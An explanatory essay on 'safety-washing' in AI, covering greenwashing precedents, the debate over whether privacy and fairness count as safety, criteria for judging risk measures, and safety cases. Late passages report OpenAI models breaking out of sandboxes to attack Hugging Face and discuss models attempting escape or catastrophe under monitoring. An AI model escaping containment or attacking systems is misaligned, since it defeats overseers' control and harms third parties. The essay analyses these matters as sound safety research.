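# Privacy, fairness and evaluation measures as AI safety work: the case for and against calling it safety-washing

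## What safety-washing means and where the term came from

Safety-washing means presenting a product, practice or piece of research as making AI safer when it does not, or does so much less than claimed. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means advertising a better environmental record than a company has. Critics apply it to AI companies, which describe many different things as safety work, from privacy tools to pledges about future models. Defenders answer that many of these measures prevent real harm, that a partial measure is better than none, and that critics often make the accusation without testing it.

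An early case is Adept, a start-up that launched in April 2022. In its press release, Adept described a model that would learn to use every software tool and API (an interface through which one program sends commands to another) that people use. Its launch text, which the blog New Savanna (2022) quoted that month, called this the "most practical and safest path to general intelligence". To support this claim, Adept said bias was easier to reduce in its models because they only operated existing software, and so were narrower in scope than giant models that write text or make decisions on their own. It also said the product would learn people's preferences from their feedback at every step.

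Those reasons don't justify calling Adept's approach the "safest" route to general intelligence. Reducing bias in an office assistant is worthwhile, but people who fear that route mostly fear other things. Learning what users prefer is also an ordinary way to improve a product. And "narrower in scope" seems at odds with a plan to operate every program people use. In the press release, David Luan, Adept's chief executive, said that true general intelligence needs models that can act as well as read and write. Such models can do more work, but also more damage. None of this proves that Adept's approach was dangerous.

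The charge is separate from "AI washing", which The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* describes as exaggerating a firm's AI capabilities.

### From hotel towels to AI

According to Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability*, the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay on hotel notices. The notices asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Reusing towels also saved the hotels money, and the reference publisher EBSCO describes this motive as central to Westerveld's complaint.

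The other stock example is the oil company Chevron. *After greenwashing* (Bowen, 2014) describes its "People Do" advertisements, which began in 1985. They showed a bear preparing to hibernate or a turtle swimming around a disused oil platform, asked whether people would go to some trouble for nature's sake, and answered "People Do". Chevron's environmental reputation improved relative to other oil companies' in the areas where the campaign ran, and in 1990 the American Marketing Association gave the campaign an award for effectiveness. In 2010, activists known as the Yes Men disrupted a later campaign by obtaining Chevron's launch plans and releasing a spoof version hours early, with slogans such as "Oil companies should clean up their messes".

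Bowen took the hoax as a sign that crude greenwashing was becoming harder to sustain, because outsiders could now check and expose it. Such checking is harder with AI, because anyone with a phone can photograph a dirty river but few people outside a company can examine a model before its release.

Technology companies faced their own version of the charge, "ethics washing", which means using talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid regulation. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, observed that people in technology policy increasingly equated "ethics" with companies' self-regulation and shallow appearances of good behaviour. Green (2021) argued that since hardly anyone opposes being ethical, the real dispute was over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it. The same argument applies to "safety".

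The word reached people who worry about AI catastrophe through *Safetywashing*, a short 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that Chevron owns. Chevron spends little on its upkeep and has spent many millions on television advertisements featuring it. According to a footnote, these figures come from a book critical of Chevron and might mislead, though the preserve and the advertisements do exist. The post argues that as AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, attracts more money and attention, more people gain by portraying their projects as more helpful to alignment than they are.

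The post's one AI example is an unnamed company that wanted to train models on every API in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The description and the wording match Adept. The author had read only the company's website, had spoken to nobody there, and acknowledged that they might be missing something, so the best-known early use of the charge was an untested guess.

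The term "safety-washing" probably predates the post. A commenter recalled hearing it a lot in 2018, mostly on Twitter, while working in AI ethics. The author had searched Google and LessWrong beforehand and found little.

### Vaintrob's tactics and harms

Lizka Vaintrob (2023) published a fuller account, *Beware safety-washing*, in January of that year. She had drafted it before she noticed the earlier post. Her definition covers a company's priorities as well as its products, so misleading people into thinking that a company cares a great deal about safety also counts as safety-washing. She argues that companies have reason to overstate their caution because more people have come to believe that powerful AI is dangerous, and real caution is difficult and may be expensive.

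She lists four things such a company might do:

- choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient and concentrate on that;
- say "safety" while meaning other qualities the public wants, such as a model that is unbiased and not hateful;
- start or enlarge a safety team and feature it in the media, without giving it much power;
- promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The last item fits her own definition badly, because a company that ridicules the worry is not pretending to address it. The item about bias is the most contentious, because it depends on fairness being separate from safety, which many people would deny.

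Vaintrob also names four harms, drawn largely from greenwashing and from "humanewashing", the practice of selling factory-farmed meat and eggs under pictures of rustic barns. First, the public and even specialists become confused about what matters, as when people who want to help the climate fixate on reusing towels. Second, people do accidental harm by working for a harmful company, or giving it money, because its image misled them. Third, a false sense of security leads people to prepare less for the problem. Fourth, a company has less reason to pay for real improvements if the label alone brings public approval.

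Vaintrob quotes a marketing survey in which animal-welfare and "natural" claims on packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. This supports the first step of the incentive argument, that labels help sell products. It doesn't show that producers then do less for their animals, and Vaintrob measures none of the four harms for AI. She writes that she is not an expert and didn't have time for a careful report. Still, the incentive argument is the one defenders most need to answer, because it can hold even when a measure does some good. Vaintrob grants that some of the tactics may be better than doing nothing.

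As remedies, she wants people to use narrower terms such as "existential safety" (protection against threats to humanity's survival) and to seek outside review of their own work. She also wants critics who call out a company to explain why the work it showcases is not enough to address the risk.

### One word for several complaints

Vaintrob and the 2022 post are both about companies that mislead people. This is the everyday sense of safety-washing, and one can check for it by comparing a company's claims with the facts. Accusations of this kind have begun to reach the courts. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, relays news that eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over what it told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, though their claims remain untested.

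Researchers have since used the word to criticize how they classify their own work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) start from differential safety progress, meaning technical improvement that raises a system's safety properties disproportionately to its other attributes. They use "safetywashing" for work that lacks this effect but that people take for safety research anyway. They compare this with ordinary computing, where engineers can fairly readily tell a faster program from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as ability and safety are in AI, someone could pass off a speed-up as security research. Greater ability can make an AI system safer in some ways and more dangerous in others, since a more capable system causes fewer random accidents but could also do more harm in malicious hands.

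This sense covers cases that the everyday sense does not. Suppose a new training method halves a model's dangerous errors because the model has become better at everything. A company that advertises the reduction is telling the truth, but if it calls the method safety research, it is safety-washing by the standard of Ren and colleagues. They also found that many safety benchmarks (fixed tests whose scores people read as measures of safety) largely track general ability.

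*Safety Washing*, a paper listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the term for a third complaint, that current evaluations systematically overestimate the safety of language models, and proposes an audit rubric for the problem. The concern is that a model may look safer on benchmarks than it is in hospitals, legal services or schools. A company could therefore report its scores honestly and still make its model seem safer than it is. The abstract presents the term as new, four years after the LessWrong post, so these discussions evidently overlap very little.

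Adept's launch is open to the first complaint because its claim was stronger than the reasons it gave. It is also open to the complaint about research labels, since a model that can operate more software is primarily a more capable model. The complaint about tests does not apply, because Adept's two reasons were arguments that involved no scores. Evidence for one complaint does not support the others. We cannot infer that a company lied from a benchmark that tracks general ability, or judge a benchmark's quality from a dishonest press release.

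### Whether the charge requires intent to deceive

Bowen traces how scholars narrowed the definition of greenwashing over two decades, ending with the economists Lyon and Maxwell, who in 2011 defined it as selective disclosure. Under this definition, a company publishes the good news about its record and withholds the bad in order to look better than it is. The definition includes intent, and economists can model it. Bowen objects that it leaves out actions whose value lies in how they look, such as Walmart's green reception area, where the company need not have hidden anything. Vaintrob's example of a powerless safety team is similar, because the team exists and every statement about it may be accurate, yet the public gets the wrong idea.

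The 2022 post is less strict. Its author thinks the most central examples of greenwashing involve deception, but is sure that some hotel signs about saving water come from people who earnestly care, and guesses that the signs do slightly more good than harm. The post also questions motives, suggesting that hotels might care less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper, and that Chevron might care less about butterflies if environmental regulations cost it less. In a footnote, Vaintrob cites a Forbes scheme that sorts ethics washers into the ignorant, the well-meaning who let their standards slip, those who stretch the truth, and brazen liars. Robin Berjon, writing about technology and ethics, holds that most of humanity's misery has been caused by people acting in good faith on values they believed were moral.

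The definition at the start does not require intent. The false security that Vaintrob describes is just as false when the company believes its own claims, and outsiders can compare a claim with a measure far more easily than they can tell what an executive believed. But the word still sounds like an accusation of lying, and without an intent requirement critics could apply it to any research team that honestly overestimated its own method. It is fairer to first establish the gap between the claim and the measure, and to allege deceit only on separate evidence that the company knew of the gap.

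Motive is a poor guide to truth, since a company can profit from a warning that is correct. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own systems could endanger humanity, Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) discussed what they stood to gain, pointing to the coming US elections and the companies' planned stock-market listings. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected instead that talk of existential risk pushes aside harms that exist today, such as military uses of AI. Vaintrob feared the opposite, that talk of bias would replace talk of the larger danger.

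### When criticism turns into contempt

In her paper, Bietti mostly warns the critics of ethics washing. She argues that their condemnation had produced "ethics bashing", which reduces ethics and moral philosophy to things like ethics boards and self-governance schemes and then dismisses all of it. She finds at least three misunderstandings behind ethics bashing: critics come to see philosophy as a communications strategy or a façade, assume that one must choose between philosophy and political representation and organising, or dismiss philosophy as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical answers. Bietti wants to keep ethics as a mode of inquiry for questioning and comparing policies, including the self-regulation that companies favour.

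Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) may be a recent example of what she had in mind. Part of the post is ordinary criticism of ethics washing, that companies hire ethicists to rubber-stamp a project and then refuse any change that would slow it down. This claim could be checked for each company. But the post also describes AI ethicists in general as recruits to a propaganda mill and calls it ridiculous to think these companies have a legitimate interest in ethics. No evidence about a particular company could change that verdict. Critics of safety-washing could make the same mistake if they dismissed safety research because of an inflated claim about one safety measure.

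In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes ethics-washing as appearing to take a worry seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British badge of product quality). He thinks disdain for this is justified, but he distrusts the picture of bad AI and innocent humans that tends to come with it. He calls that picture "us-washing". His example is a note he once saw taped to a railway station's cash register, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who order workers to smile should not be surprised to have built chatbots that commiserate on cue, and that consumers share the blame with producers. This is a fair point about self-flattery, but it is less help in judging a specific safety claim, where it matters that one company made the claim and the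 public did not.

### The measures in dispute

The argument over safety-washing centres on five kinds of measure. Privacy-enhancing technologies limit what others can learn from personal data while a company still uses it. Fairness constraints force a model to keep a chosen statistic, such as its loan approval rate, equal or nearly equal across groups. Alignment training comes after a model's first stage of training and makes it follow instructions and stated values. Safety evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, on public benchmarks or in a company's own trials before release. Voluntary commitments are pledges that no law requires a company to make or keep. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google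 DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier commitments.

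## Whether privacy and fairness work counts as safety work

Some critics hold that a company is safety-washing if it presents privacy-enhancing technologies and fairness constraints as safety work, even if these methods do everything it promises, because they don't consider data leaks and discrimination to be safety problems. Others think both plainly are.

### The narrow view

On the narrow view, "safety" refers to severe harms, chiefly loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down, and misuse that could kill large numbers of people. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, about this question. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for having banks use AI to make fair loans, because the two problems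 call for different thinking.

If "safety" covers both problems, a company can make progress on the easier one and take credit for progress on the harder one. Vaintrob listed this as a safety-washing tactic. A chatbot that never insults anyone might still help someone make a nerve agent, and a customer who hears that it is "safe" can't tell which of these risks the company checked.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), warns that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions differ among cultures and between applications. This difficulty is one reply to the narrow view, but it doesn't refute it, because solving a hard problem doesn't solve a separate one.

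Albergotti also argues that one term shouldn't cover every effect of AI, because no single agency or profession could handle them all. He asks readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also handling discrimination, retraining, product safety and carbon emissions. This is a good argument for separate agencies, but it gives less support for separate terms. Hospitals, for example, assign fire precautions and medication errors to different staff but treat both as safety matters.

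He also reports a worry that putting content moderation under the same heading as bioweapons will lead conservatives to dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that many of the broader issues, such as fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, have some support in both parties. A topic's unpopularity is relevant to how campaigners should talk about it, but not to how much harm it does.

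Both sides claim that their meaning came first. Nelson says academics and companies' "trust and safety" teams always used a broad definition, which the UK government then tried to narrow in 2023. According to Albergotti, the phrase "AI safety" belonged for most of the previous decade to a small group worried about catastrophe, while people who studied bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in other fields. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds precedents for both meanings. It concludes that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase itself, yet an influential 2016 research agenda defined the field by "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design, which could include a biased loan model.

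### The broad view

The broad view starts with the people AI already harms. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, July 2023), Lazar and Nelson observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. If so, a company can exploit the narrow meaning of "safety" too, by funding research on future dangers and dropping work on present ones.

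Lazar and Nelson concluded that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means studying the technical system together with the social systems around it. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, Lazar and Nelson argue that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, so making AI safe includes protecting those values. This argument widens the list of harms that AI safety covers. But it gives less support than it seems to a company selling a privacy tool or a fairness constraint, because both are technical fixes, which Lazar and Nelson consider insufficient.

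Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most careful argument for the broad view. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They judge this definition by whether it explains what unites the field and whether using it would help reduce harm.

On the first standard, they point out that severe and ordinary harms often share causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Methods such as training on human preferences also apply to both. A definition limited to catastrophe would count only part of this work as safety work.

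On the second, they compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent, another considers only catastrophes, and a third accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first to reduce harm most, because it rules nothing out in advance. They respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would then lose money by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, it will still rank first, though they suspect that it won't.

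This comparison is close to true by construction, since a community that ranks projects by harm prevented will naturally do well at preventing harm. Real companies also weigh cost, publicity and how easily they can show a result, which is why defenders of the narrow view fear that companies will replace work on catastrophic risk with privacy and fairness work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fairly counter that a company could equally talk about distant catastrophe while resisting effective regulation. They call this safety-washing too, so either definition of safety work leaves room for it.

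Their definition also has limits. It leaves out questions about who may legitimately hold power, and work whose main goal is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. They note that the dispute over whether anyone can measure fairness affects whether fairness research can be harm reduction at all. The definition also classifies projects by their aim, so a fairness constraint that is meant to reduce harm but fails is still safety research. A company can therefore be correct in calling its work "safety research" without having shown that anyone is safer.

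### What researchers publish under the name

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, addressed this question by reviewing published research. They warn that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of that risk.

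They searched two large research indexes for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. The indexes yielded 2,666 papers and the citations another 117. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning unreliable or unusual data that cause a model to make mistakes. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction, along with the papers that discuss extinction directly.

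The review shows that much safety research has little to do with human extinction, but it is much weaker evidence that privacy and fairness belong in the field. Privacy violations appear under two of the eight types, lack of monitoring and system misspecification (getting a system's requirements wrong), and fairness has no type of its own. The search terms partly explain this, because "robust" brings in many papers about noisy data, while neither "fair" nor "private" was among the words used to identify safety papers.

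The sample also underrepresents the narrow view. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search in November 2023 and acknowledge that they left out most papers without peer review and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the thinking about catastrophe appears. They also say they don't mean to downplay existential risk.

### The reversed charge

Other critics say that talk of catastrophe is itself safety-washing. Their standard example is the AI Safety Summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a comment from a Dutch research programme, draws on the Delft researcher Roel Dobbe to argue that the summit's focus on the most advanced models drew attention away from documented harms and human-rights violations. It also objects that Sunak's guest list left out groups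 that AI systems already harm.

The comment also criticises the companies' methods. Training a model on human feedback makes its output more acceptable and reliable, but safety engineers have long known that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm arises from how people and other systems use it. AlgoSoc also distrusts certification, citing the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered staff to retest peanuts contaminated with salmonella until a test came back negative.

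The engineering point is convincing, and it applies equally to a fairness constraint that engineers test separately from the bank or hospital that uses it. The point about attention is harder to accept, because AlgoSoc offers no measure of attention. In a speech timed to coincide with the summit, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that even this speech anchored policymaking to "safe AI", but the speech did not ignore present harms.

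AlgoSoc also wrote that the only proof of the superintelligence scenarios comes from science fiction. That may still be true of the most extreme scenarios, but severe misuse now looks less remote. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of AI being used in real cyberattacks. They also reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

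In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, Tafani (2022) argues that "algorithmic fairness" and "value alignment" are both ethics washing, because they offer a technical repair where the right response may be to ban the automated decision. She compares such talk to a pickpocket who points into the distance while taking a wallet. Machine-learning systems judge people by the statistical groups they fall into, she argues, so they go on discriminating even after engineers remove a known bias. For example, someone might pay more for a loan because he buys the same brand of beer as people who defaulted. She also argues that moral judgement would require a general intelligence that these systems lack.

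Tafani is right that a fairness score can't determine whether a bank should automate loans at all. She is less convincing about the purpose of fairness work, because corporate funding of ethics research is a conflict of interest but doesn't show that a particular fairness constraint fails, or that its designers wanted to avoid the law. Bias measurements can also help the regulators she wants to strengthen, since evidence of discrimination supports the case for a ban. She uses such evidence herself when she cites a report that researchers had produced many bias metrics without reducing bias.

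### How official texts sort the terms

A company accused of misusing the word "safety" might point to an official definition, but there are several. NIST's framework is guidance for organisations that manage AI risks. The European Commission's (2025) voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers copyright and "Safety and Security" in separate chapters. Governments requested the *International AI Safety Report*, a summary of research, after the Bletchley summit.

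| Text | Included under safety | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | Danger to human life, health, property or the environment | Privacy, fairness, security and transparency, each as a separate quality of trustworthy AI |
| European Commission, 2025 | Four risks that companies must always assess, and other large-scale risks, including those to fundamental rights | Copyright; models that are not among the most advanced |
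| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Criminal uses, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs and human autonomy | Bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright |

NIST's definition separates safety from fairness without adopting the narrow view, because it covers damage to property and harm short of death. The two categories still overlap, since a diagnostic model that misses a disease more often in one group of patients is unfair and also endangers health. Work on that bias would be safety work under NIST's wording. NIST is now revising the framework.

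The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists "health, safety, and fundamental rights" as separate items in its objective, as the Act does. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also draw up a list of other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's (2025) analysis of the code. A company therefore has to consider whether its model poses a large-scale threat to privacy, but privacy is not one of the four risks it must always assess. The chairs whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

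Civil-society groups had objected to this ranking in a joint letter that CDT (2025) published that March. They said the third draft made it optional to consider risks to fundamental rights, which departed from an international consensus, and cited the first *International AI Safety Report* as an example. The second edition of that report, published less than a year after the letter, dropped bias and privacy.

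Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel that considers broader concerns. This divides the work with the panel and doesn't imply that bias is trivial. The report still covers scams and effects on jobs, so severity doesn't explain the choice either. Nelson was a senior adviser to the new edition and Kasirzadeh was in its writing group, although the report doesn't necessarily represent their views.

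American usage has been no more consistent. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the 2022 Blueprint addressed discrimination and bias under "Safe and Effective Systems", whereas NIST separated them from safety the next year. According to Albergotti, the mandate of the US government's AI Safety Institute in early 2024 ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Because official usage varies this much, classifying fairness work as safety is not enough to show that a company is safety-washing.

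### Naming the harm

The "safety" label misleads when people take a claim about one harm as a claim about another. Adept invited this confusion when it cited lower bias as a reason to call its route to general intelligence the safest. People can also make the reverse mistake. If a company calls a model "safe" because it refused to help with bioweapons, a job applicant still doesn't know whether the model will screen her CV fairly.

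Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggested to Albergotti that people name their specific concern, so that someone worried about deepfakes talks about deepfakes. A company describing a privacy tool could say that its chatbot reveals personal details from its training data less often than the previous version did. Researchers who work on biased diagnoses and think extinction is a remote prospect could call their work safety work without misleading anyone, as long as they say which danger they are reducing.

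Precise claims also expose trade-offs that a general word hides. NIST warns that when data are sparse, a privacy technique can make a model less accurate, which can affect fairness. A hospital using such a technique might protect its patients' records but make worse predictions for a small minority of them. Calling the model "safer" would hide the worse predictions from the patients they affect.

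## How to test whether a measure reduces risk

In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob wanted critics to explain where a company's safety work falls short. To do that, they need criteria that would apply equally to a company they admire. These seven cover most disputes:

1. The claim names the harm. Otherwise nobody can tell what would count as success. "Our assistant is safer" fails, while "our assistant suggests fewer wrong drug doses" passes.
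2. The measure acts on a cause of that harm, or the harm will continue regardless. Forbidding fraud in the terms of service does little about people who never meant to obey them.
3. It covers enough of the routes to the harm, because people who find one route closed may take another. A filter on a company's own chatbot doesn't affect anyone who downloads the model and runs it at home.
4. It holds up when people try to defeat it, since tests with cooperative users reveal little about determined ones. A filter that catches a request in English may miss it in Welsh.
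5. The company would not have done it anyway for profit. If it would have, the measure is no evidence that the company gives up anything for safety. A shop's chatbot that makes fewer mistakes also saves the shop money on refunds.
6. Outsiders can check it, because companies have reason to overrate their own work. A company could let an independent team try new attacks on its filter.
7. Total risk falls even after counting the extra use that the measure makes possible. Better brakes don't help if drivers treat them as a reason to go much faster.

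Coverage and resistance to attack are hard to establish because a company's testers have to anticipate what everyone else will try. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) accept in *Safety Cases* that a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) will always miss some attacks. They ask developers to show instead that the red team is about as good at finding attacks as the system's users will be. This is still hard to show, since users may together spend far more effort than the testers did looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules).

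Programmers keep finding ways to make existing models more capable, so a model that was harmless in testing may become dangerous later. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the model to fail even at easier versions of the dangerous task, which leaves a margin of safety. If a model can't find a weakness in a program even after someone shows it the right file, it probably can't break into a company alone.

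The model itself may also be the attacker. OpenAI had kept models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, but in July 2026 its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

The profit criterion is a better test of a company's priorities than of whether a measure reduces risk, since a safeguard that makes money can prevent just as much harm as one that costs money. The criterion matters when a company cites the measure as proof of its priorities. It also differs from the differential safety progress that Ren and colleagues look for, which compares gains in safety with gains in ability.

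OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack does fairly well on the profit criterion. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, and stricter security requirements have caused significant costs and delays to research. A company probably wouldn't spend that much just to make its product more pleasant to use. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prevent a second break-in, and high costs don't show that the monitoring works.

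### A hypothetical filter

Suppose the use of a chatbot leads to an expected 1,000 successful frauds a year, 200 of which (20%) involve fake invoices. If the company adds a filter that blocks 90% of the invoice fraud, it prevents 180 frauds, and the expected total falls to 820.

The company can truthfully advertise that its filter blocks 90% of invoice fraud, but not that its chatbot is 90% safer, because total harms have fallen by only 18%. The 18% figure assumes that fraudsters give up when the filter stops them. If half of the 180 blocked frauds succeed by another method, 910 harms remain.

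Now suppose the filter justifies a wider release, and use rises by half. If harm grows in proportion to use, the total becomes 820 × 1.5, or 1,230 frauds a year. That is 230 more than before the filter, even though each conversation is 18% less likely to end in fraud.

More generally, let *s* be the share of harm that comes through the filtered route, *b* the fraction of that harm the filter blocks, and *g* the growth in use. The new total is 1,000 × (1 − *sb*) × (1 + *g*). With the numbers above, the total falls only if use grows by less than about 22%. A perfect filter on the same route would raise this limit only to 25%, because the other routes would still cause 800 harms. Covering more routes would help much more. If the filter blocked 90% of the harm on routes that cause 80% of all harm, 280 harms would remain, or 420 after the wider release.

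A critic and the company could agree on all these numbers but disagree about whether the filter caused the wider release. If the company would have gone ahead anyway, there would have been 1,500 harms without the filter, so it prevented 270. If the company would otherwise have held back, the filter led to 230 more. The company's announcement is useful evidence of which is true. If the company cites the filter as the reason a wider release is now acceptable, critics can fairly count the harm from the extra use against the filter. The extra use may also bring benefits or draw people away from a more dangerous rival, and the calculation leaves out both.

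### What a safety case adds

If harms fall from 1,000 to 820, 820 may still be too many. To argue that 820 is acceptable, a company needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

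Six British industries use safety cases. Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to AI catastrophes, by which they mean devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They give the example of a 0.1% limit on the probability that a system causes such a catastrophe during the period the case covers. They add that the term could also apply to harmful bias in other contexts.

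The method has six steps. The developer first describes the whole system and where it will operate. It then replaces the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific ones, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) won't leave the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about where the system will operate, for example that customers who can modify the model will follow the terms of service. It then divides the system into parts and argues that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own. Finally, it argues that the parts are also unlikely to cause such an outcome in combination.

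Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments that a model is safe by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. He might be an infant, as when a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. He might be in jail, as when monitoring and other controls stop the model. He might be someone who doesn't steal. Or the head of the security service might vouch that the diamond is secure, which corresponds to trusting a credible AI adviser's judgement of another AI. Developers can argue today that weak models lack the ability to do serious harm, but this argument will fail as models become more capable.

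Unlike a list of measures, a safety case shows how the measures depend on one another. A list might include an output filter, secure servers and red-team testing. In a safety case, the argument for the filter requires that nobody can steal the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the filter. If the servers prove insecure, the argument for the filter fails too, although the filter would still look like a working safeguard on the list.

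A safety case can also use test results to estimate risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will shut down all its models the first time it catches one attempting a catastrophe. In staged tests, 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 49%, and the rest fail unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues divide the chance that an attempt succeeds by the chance that it either succeeds or is caught. This gives 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or a 2% chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If there is a 4% chance that the models make any competent attempt, the overall risk is 0.08%, just under the example limit.

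This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but a model could learn from failures that nobody noticed. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by letting the model practise before the developer measures its success rate. The 4% is harder to defend because it depends on predicting how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity, which a staged test can only imitate.

A safety case can look complete but omit an important danger. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that evaluators may not notice such gaps. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who raised a similar concern after investigating the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan. They recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial.

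### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is an attempt to apply this idea before a model is finished. OpenAI wants developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that AI's complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

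Many of the guidelines are measures that could equally appear on a list. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes manual review of training data, tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and repeated attacks on the company's own sandboxes. Other guidelines concern the argument itself. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must look for flaws in the case and write a dissent that includes an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected training.

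The dissent resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend, except that its author works for OpenAI. The reviewers with a veto, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, also work there. David Robinson, a safety transparency lead who recently left the company, doubts that its culture can support this kind of work. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as writing that OpenAI and other labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than older dangerous industries.

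In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the guidelines a good aspirational list and thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. But he didn't think this would produce a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He also wanted OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. This would improve the evidence, because a company that counts only successful escapes learns little about how often its models try to escape.

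The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. As The Indian Express notes, they don't apply to OpenAI staff's use of a finished model or to its public release, so a good case for training a model would not justify releasing it.

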